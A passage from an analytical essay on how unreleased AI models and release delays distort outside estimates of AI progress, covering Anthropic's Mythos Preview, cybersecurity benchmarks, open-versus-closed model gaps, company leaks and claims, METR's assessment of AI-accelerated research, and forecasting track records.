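| Opus 4.6 by release, Mythos Preview by internal use | 19 | 154 |

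The measured pace more than triples from the first row to the last, although the models and scores are the same. The excess over the long-term trend grows much less, from 5.8 to 7.4 points, because eight earlier models determine the trend line.

Later models give better evidence. In June, Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview. The old trend would have added 2.3 points in the 63 days between the two announcements. Anthropic concluded that the trend had continued at its old rate, "simply shifted up" by the jump in April. In the first table's terms, Mythos Preview looks like a one-time gain.

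Mythos 5's score rules out the fastest scenario but not every acceleration. At 67.4 points a year, the model would have scored about 170.5, far above its 95 percent interval of 157.3 to 165.4. At 28.8 points a year, the pace Anthropic found with the join at Opus 4.5, it would have scored about 163.9, inside the interval. Two months were too short to tell a near-doubling of the pace from no change.

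Anthropic had other reasons to doubt that AI had doubled its speed. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but it can't publish the details because they concern sensitive research. It also points out that any speedup visible in Mythos Preview's score would have come from the older models that helped build it, since help from Mythos Preview itself would show up only in later models.

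In an informal poll, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Anthropic estimated that this gain sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. It calculated that a full doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold speedup of research staff would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is much closer to a doubling than Anthropic's calculation implies.

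A simpler cause of the jump is model size. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Mythos Preview is larger than Opus, so it gained from both the passage of time and its size. Opus 4.7 supports this view because it came out nine days after Mythos Preview and stayed on the old trend line, as a model of the usual size should if nothing else had changed.

### What METR could measure

METR's time horizon estimate is too uncertain to confirm or refute the leap. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test were 16 hours or longer.

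Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, which is within METR's interval. If time horizons double every 131 days, 12 hours on February 5 becomes about 16.6 hours by April 7. METR's figure therefore matches the existing trend, except that it is a minimum. The online analysis had converted the jump on Anthropic's index into a time horizon of 87 hours, well above the top of METR's interval, but METR warns that its measurements in this range are unstable. METR also tested a weaker version than the one Anthropic scored.

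### How large was the leap in hacking ability?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, so the public debate was mostly about those skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a dedicated index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the industry's trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to customers on April 23, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

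Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests. Epoch AI found two explanations. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, so the stronger model had little room to score higher.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws that somebody has already described. Finding unknown flaws is a different skill, and Epoch AI found no public, unsaturated benchmark for it. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, but this evidence is indirect and may be weaker than it first appears.

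But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching far harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor new flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably better at judging how serious a flaw is and at avoiding false alarms, which saves human reviewers time.

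The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also saw rapid progress before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

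Counting only complete attacks can make progress look more sudden than it is. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted by thezvi, imagines an AI that starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. If a benchmark contains only tasks that require an IQ of 120, the AI scores zero for twenty years and then 100 percent. Alexander thinks Mythos Preview's hacking skills mostly reflect steady progress of this kind, since scores on the benchmark CyBench had climbed from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months. thezvi replies that crossing the threshold is sometimes what matters. An attack that gets halfway does little damage, so steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden change in danger.

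Officials in several countries met with banks in April to discuss the risks, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. By May, a month after the announcement, the alarm had partly faded. Some people in cybersecurity thought the wider reaction had been overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The quiet month was weak evidence about the model's abilities, because only selected organizations could use it, and they were using it for defense.

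### A leap for Anthropic, less of one for the industry

The five-month jump comes from comparing Anthropic's models only with one another. The technologist Ramez Naam tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI and found no acceleration once other companies' models were included. By this account, Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion meant anything. thezvi thought it did but still preferred to compare Claude with Claude, because the index may understate all Claude models in the same way.

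Scores from June support Naam's conclusion. Claude Fable 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, scored about 162.5 on the public ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April. Extending the trend for reasoning models from GPT-5 at 14 points a year gives about 161.8 for the day Fable 5 came out. Fable 5 was less than a point above that trend, which is less than three weeks of progress.

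Anthropic therefore made a real one-time gain of about five months on its own earlier pace, but most of that gain only brought it level with the industry's trend. The model was also well ahead of the industry at exploiting known flaws. The evidence for a lasting change of pace is much weaker, and the claim of eight months of progress in two months depends on a slope that could double or triple if the dating changed by a few weeks.

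### Two views of the same spring

Between April and June 2026, people who read Anthropic's system cards and people who only used its products saw progress at different times.

| Date | What readers of system cards learned | What Claude customers got |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend | Nothing new; the best model was still Opus 4.6 (public ECI 156) |
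| April 16 | Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 (public ECI 157) |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 was also weaker than Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index | Fable 5 (public ECI about 162.5) |
| June 12 | No new results | Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 |

A reader of the cards saw a leap in April and ordinary progress in June. A customer got about one ECI point in the ten weeks from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, less than half of what Anthropic's trend would predict, and then more than five points in the next eight weeks. In late April the customer had reason to think that progress was slowing, while the reader of the cards was worrying about a sudden acceleration. (The first column uses Anthropic's own index, so its points are not directly comparable with those in the second.)

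Anthropic said in its announcement of Opus 4.7 that the model was "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview, and Axios put this in a headline, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the system card for Opus 4.8, which it published on May 28, Anthropic also names Mythos Preview as its most capable model. Customers who followed the news could learn that a better model existed, but they couldn't find out what it was like to use.

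thezvi collected claims that Anthropic had made Mythos up, and noted that outsiders could not run their usual benchmarks without access to the model. For two months, the best evidence about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, its partners and a few official testers.

Reading about a model and using it can also leave different impressions on the same person. In April, thezvi thought that Mythos Preview was not a break in the trend after accounting for its size. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written in June after trying Fable 5, the same writer reported a "step change" because the model could suddenly help with work that had not been worth bringing to earlier models.

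People's impressions of progress also depend on what they use AI for. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom thezvi quotes, sees a growing gap between people who write software with the best models and people who use weaker models for simple tasks. An evaluation index shows both groups the same curve, but the second group may notice little change in daily use, even after a general release.

The public frontier also moved backward. Customers had Fable 5 for three days, then had to return to Opus 4.8 during the suspension until Anthropic restored access. A chart of record-setting models shows only the rise on June 9, because a record stays on the chart even when nobody can use the model.

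The same split appeared in October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). At the time, only selected users could try Carbon, so the ranking was a good guide to the best model with published results but not to the best one customers could buy.

### DeepSeek R1 and the lead that seemed to vanish

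Release timing can also distort comparisons between companies. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. Many commentators concluded that China had nearly caught up with the United States.

R1 was close to the best American models that people could use. It scored 139.3 on the ECI, about 3 points below o1, which OpenAI had released in full a month earlier. It also matched several scores of o1-preview, the first public version of o1, which put DeepSeek 130 days behind by release dates.

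This comparison assumes that both companies released their models equally soon after building them. If OpenAI held its model back for longer than DeepSeek did, the difference must be added to the four months:

real lead = lead by release dates + OpenAI's delay − DeepSeek's delay.

OpenAI's delay in releasing o1 was between about two weeks and ten months. If DeepSeek released R1 without delay, OpenAI's real lead was between about 5 and 14 months. The upper figure is too high because it measures from OpenAI's early research to DeepSeek's finished product.

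DeepSeek also took some time to release its work. It offered a preview of an R1 model in its chat app in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, so some of the development came well before the January release. But the full R1 was built on DeepSeek V3, whose weights the company published on December 26, only 25 days before it released R1. DeepSeek can't have spent many months polishing and testing the finished model.

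OpenAI also had better models in January than the ones its customers could use. It had announced o3 on December 20, a month before R1, but did not release it until April. The released version scored 146.8, more than 7 points above R1, or about six months of progress. The December version may have been a different model, so this score is only a rough guide to what OpenAI had in January. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model that must have existed when R1 came out. It scored 141.0, also slightly better than R1.

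The gap between R1 and the documented frontier was therefore about twice as large as the gap between R1 and the public frontier. Most of the public had no reason to compare R1 with the documented frontier, since they could try R1 for free but could not try o3.

In the January 2025 essay that also dates the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amodei argued that the comparison should start from training, and put DeepSeek V3 near the level of American models that were 7 to 10 months older. V3 was released only two months after the improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about a point higher on the ECI. Amodei had a stake in the argument as the head of a competitor that favored limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders could not check when Anthropic had trained its model. Still, dating both models by training instead of release can turn a lead of two months into one of seven or more.

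The delay explains only part of the reaction. How little DeepSeek said it had spent on training also alarmed investors, because it raised doubts about future demand for chips. R1 was also a strong model for an open-weight release. A 2026 analysis of open and closed models found that the gap between them was smallest around the time R1 came out.

### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Several later estimates of the size of these gaps differ because they compare different groups of models, on different tests and by different rules.

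| Comparison | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Open and closed models on public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models on private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
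| Chinese and American models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI compares the best open-weight model on each day with past record-holders. It counts the open model as having caught up with a past record-holder unless the older model was clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. Under this generous rule, open models lag by four months. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The stricter figure fits better with the average difference in scores, which was 8 points, or six to seven months of progress at recent rates.

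Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a typical case. It scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. The first model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from a separate analysis of 17 tests. For each test, it set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months from when the first closed model passed each one to when the first open model did. On private tests, whose questions developers can't see, the gap was almost twice as long as on public ones. Developers of open models may train more directly for public tests, or may fail to remove the questions from their training data. The measured gap on private tests could also be somewhat too long, since evaluators often run open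 models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly.

The gap between Chinese and American models only partly overlaps with the gap between open and closed models, because OpenAI has published open-weight models and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries includes no models from after December 2025, so it leaves out most of the releases in the 2026 estimates.

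All of these estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model is released. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap may be larger. For example, when Kimi K2.6 came out, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for eight weeks, but that model did not count toward the closed frontier.

Models in the Mythos class reached the public 3.5 months after their makers started using them. If other closed models have the same delay and open models are released immediately, a measured gap of 4 months between closed and open models is really 7.5 months. On private tests, the same correction turns a gap of 8 to 10 months into roughly a year. But developers of open models also test and use them before release, and hardly any publish when they started. If their delay is 1.5 months, the correction shrinks from 3.5 months to 2.

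To judge how far ahead American researchers are, an analyst needs the dates when companies first had each model. The measured gap of 4 to 10 months is more useful for predicting when anyone will be able to download a model as good as Mythos Preview, provided that the count starts at general release, as it did in the data. Counting from June 9, 2026, gives a date between October 2026 and April 2027. Starting from February 24 would make that estimate more than three months too early. In April, thezvi expected open models to take longer, one to two years.

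Holding a model back may also lengthen the actual gap between a company and its rivals. Rivals can't distill a model until they can query it, so part of their catching up may begin only when the model becomes available.

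## What claims and leaks about unreleased models tell outsiders

Anyone can test a model in general release, but outsiders learn about an unreleased model only when somebody decides to talk about it. A company may announce a result or publish statistics, an employee may make a remark or call a reporter, or an outside assessor may get access. Each source tends to pass on some facts and leave out others.

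Companies mostly announce successes and rarely list the problems on which their models failed. OpenAI acknowledged this selection when it called a set of scientific case studies with GPT-5 "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". Skeptics could look for GPT-5's failures themselves, but they can't do that with an unreleased model.

Leaks are probably biased in the opposite direction, toward problems. When a model performs as planned, employees have little reason to call a reporter, and the reporter has little to write about. Missed targets and internal disputes make better stories. For example, employees told Mills that their companies' models were too dangerous to release.

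Public remarks by staff are usually too vague to show how much a model has improved. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "new class of intelligence", according to The Decoder. OpenAI's chief scientist called progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps. GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than 2 ECI points above the trend for reasoning models. OpenAI's next record-setting model, GPT-6 Astra, added about 7 points in a period when the trend would have added 5. Both men's remarks had some basis, but nobody could have worked out these numbers from them.

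Company statistics look more exact, but their reliability depends heavily on how the company collected them. In April 2026 Anthropic published its staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) similarly considered a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

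Outside assessors can choose their own questions, but the company decides what they may see and publish.

### The Orion leaks

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought it was not reliably better than earlier models at coding. A few days later Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal hopes and that Anthropic's largest model was behind schedule. Many commentators concluded that AI as a whole had reached diminishing returns.

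On December 20, about six weeks after the first report, OpenAI previewed o3 and said it had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved no more than 2 percent. Orion came out as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025.

| Model | Kind | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Without reasoning | 129.4 |
| GPT-4.5 (Orion), February 2025 | Without reasoning | About 138 |
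| o1, December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
| o3, April 2025 | Reasoning | About 147 |

The leaks were largely right about Orion, which fell short of o1, a model that was already public. But readers applied them to the whole field, when they described only what companies were getting from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI was then making its fastest progress by teaching models to reason.

Readers in November 2024 had some evidence against the gloomy view, since OpenAI's o1-preview, released two months earlier, showed that the new method worked. But they did not know how much more progress OpenAI had already made with it.

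Within six weeks of a leak that made progress look too slow, the o3 preview made the coming product look too strong. The released version solved only about 10 percent of FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, on a somewhat different set of problems and with more computation.

### The Olympiad medal of July 2025

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students. The model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Three former medalists had graded its answers for OpenAI. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an unreleased version of Gemini, whose answers the contest's own officials had graded.

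Publicly available models did far worse when given the same problems in the ordinary way. In a test by MathArena, an academic benchmark project, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 points, but a bronze medal required 19. On August 1, Google gave subscribers to its most expensive plan a faster version of its medal-winning system, which Google rated at bronze level. On November 27, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. Going by these dates, the public waited 131 days for a gold-level model.

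Another result from the same week makes that number doubtful. Two researchers got five correct solutions from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by having it repeatedly check and correct its own drafts. If their result counts, the public already had a gold-level model in July, but most users lacked the procedure and the computing budget. The results companies announce for unreleased models usually reflect both a better model and a way of running it that uses more computing power, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

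Later tests on the 2025 problems are less reliable than the first ones, because the solutions were online by then and could have been in the training data. A new contest would have been a fairer test of the models released that autumn.

The medal was real, but anyone who took it as a preview of OpenAI's next product, GPT-5, expected too much. GPT-5 came out 19 days after the announcement and was a different model, as OpenAI had said in advance. OpenAI had also said that it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

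### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an advanced AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, it published hundreds of further results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits these to an "internal frontier model" and links that phrase to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the same model apparently produced both and existed by September at the latest.

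The October release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Unlike most announcements, it came with a count of attempts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of them. The true rate could be higher, because one family may settle several problems. The meaning of the rate also depends on how hard the problems were, because open problems range from famous conjectures to minor questions that few people have tried to answer.

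OpenAI also said that most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If failed attempts took as much computation as successful ones, each family of results took the equivalent of about 32 hours. A university department could easily afford that, so lack of access to the model, rather than computing cost, kept outsiders from doing the same in this case. The model had no confirmed release date.

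The model also needed little help. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Not all had a formal proof that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that those without one may contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published his proof as millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved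 the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

The proof establishes that by November Anthropic had a system that could, with a mathematician's guidance, solve a problem that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. This sets a minimum for the company's internal capability in mathematics, but outsiders learned of it late, because the ability must have existed before the announcement. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said, "I just could not live if I waited even longer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). He announced the proof when he was no longer willing to wait, so the date of the announcement doesn't show when the system gained the ability.

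Outsiders also can't tell from a proof how much computing it took, how many other famous problems the model failed to solve, or how much Alpöge contributed. Working with Claude involves more than typing one prompt, and another user might have made no progress with the same model.

Results in mathematics may also make these models look more capable overall than they are, because companies can reward a correct proof automatically in training more easily than a good business plan or hiring decision. METR had found the same unevenness across tasks in its study of four companies early in the year.

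The autumn's evidence differs a good deal in how much it reveals and in who can check it:

| Evidence | What it shows | Attempts | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One extraordinary success | Not shown by the proof | Anyone who can run Lean |
| OpenAI's October mathematics | 372 families of results | About 4,000 problems | Anyone, for results with formal proofs; specialists for the rest |
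| OpenAI's research tasks | 46 percent success on tasks of two to four hours | Tasks that researchers gave to agents | OpenAI |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Progress about twice as fast as before | Not a success rate | METR, which saw evidence that it may not publish |

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

Unlike a proof, a success rate measures how often a model manages the work people give it. In November, OpenAI published estimates for its own researchers' use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

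| Time a person would need | Finished without human help, March 2026 | Finished without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Their success also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

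Claude Opus 4.6 had a METR time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time on research tasks of two to four hours unless a person stepped in. The models and tasks are different, and METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request depends on code and plans that the agent may not know about. Still, anyone who took a 12-hour time horizon to mean that AI could take over a researcher's day would have been far too optimistic.

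OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) and published on September 6. An AI classifier labels each session by whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If the November figures follow the same rule, they could overstate the success rate. For example, if a fifth of all sessions were uncertain and all of them were failures, the rate would be 37 percent instead of 46.

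The rise since March could also come partly from a change in the tasks. In an invented case, agents do only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, at the success rates above. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent with no improvement in the models. OpenAI reported that its researchers were using agents much more for monitoring by August, but it also found them delegating more complex work, which would lower the rate. A breakdown by task type for both months would show which effect was stronger.

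According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Meanwhile, the amount of work the agents did was growing fast. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

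None of these figures measures an unreleased model on its own. OpenAI's researchers use a changing mix of models and tools, and GPT-6 Astra went from internal testing to general release midway through the period. The success rates describe what AI was doing inside the company, which many outsiders want to know, but they don't measure the gap between the best internal and best public models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

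METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the effect of unreleased models on the trend. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, at the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

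METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

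In June, Anthropic found that its trend had jumped with Mythos Preview and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this view is still defensible if you look only at public models, but that the pace itself has clearly increased once the internal models are included. (Mowshowitz publishes as thezvi, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The headline estimate rose only slightly, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards to about 1.9, but a lasting acceleration has quite different consequences from a single jump.

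Mixing release dates with internal-use dates could also produce part of an apparent speedup. Suppose a chart places older models at their release dates and the newest ones at their first internal use, 2.5 months before any release. Progress that took 14.5 months when dated consistently would appear to have taken 12, and a true acceleration of about 1.6 times would look like 1.9 times. The error would account for about a third of the apparent speedup.

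The estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since it was behind OpenAI before Mythos Preview and a company that closes a gap must improve faster than the frontier does.

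METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's access was also limited, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

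In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to check the result by calculating how much faster Anthropic's staff would have to work for the pace of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Better models come from more training computation and from better algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computation for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, labor must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra estimates that the labor speedup needed today is roughly 10 times.

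Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from internal models. This fits surprisingly well, but the fit depends on how one converts productivity gains into progress. In April, Anthropic calculated that doubling its progress would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported. By that calculation, a factor of 12 is far too small. The doubts about staff surveys also apply to the new number.

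The assessment also shows that a company's public wording can leave out useful information. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public wording wasn't false, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

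METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review became public on November 5, 83 days after Anthropic published its own version. News about the pace of research can therefore reach outsiders as late as the models do.

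### Can outsiders trust impressive hints?

Companies have good reasons to let people believe that they have an extraordinary unreleased model, since the belief helps them raise money, hire researchers and worry competitors. Anthropic's shares had begun trading only weeks before Alpöge announced the proof, and the news greatly helped the company's reputation. A skeptic may reasonably treat every such hint as marketing until a model is released.

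That objection is weakest in mathematics. Voss writes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (2026) that a Lean archive "either compiles or it doesn't". A mathematician has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, and the computer checks the other 250,000 pages. Outsiders therefore don't have to trust Anthropic about the mathematics, but they still rely on the company to say which model did the work, how much Anthropic's mathematician steered it and how long it took.

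Outsiders cannot check the 46 percent figure, because only OpenAI can read the sessions behind it. The figure is more credible because OpenAI published unflattering numbers alongside it. A company that wanted only to impress would be unlikely to report that its agents fail at three-quarters of one important kind of coding.

Not all of the incentives favor exaggeration. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR that might have made the company's progress look more impressive, and its public wording in August was the more modest version. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and that METR's result should not have surprised anyone who believed them. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

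Outsiders could test past hints once a release followed. The public could try Orion 110 days after the first leak and download a gold-level Olympiad model 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. Mathematicians can check the results OpenAI published in October, but they can't give its model their own problems. Unless OpenAI releases the model, they can judge it only by the problems OpenAI chose.

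## How much release timing explains the errors of forecasters and the press

Forecasters and reporters rarely see a company's newest models, so some of their mistakes about AI progress may come from old information. They would have made other mistakes even if companies had released every model the day they finished it. Forecasts are easier to test than news stories because a forecaster commits to a number and a date.

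### The forecasting record

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

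Todd's own forecasts were part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members as experts from industry, academia and policy. In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. These forecasts were more bullish than most of the panel's, but the best score reached about 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

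A different group predicted results on the same benchmark much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mostly through X and its newsletter. Many were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

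| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
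| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The Forecasting Research Institute also held an earlier tournament, in 2022, for 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of the questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that occurred on four measures, and experts gave 24.6 percent. For one of the four, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

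Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In a survey six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI scientists made forecasts covering 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged those forecasts "just right" overall.

### What a release delay can and cannot hide

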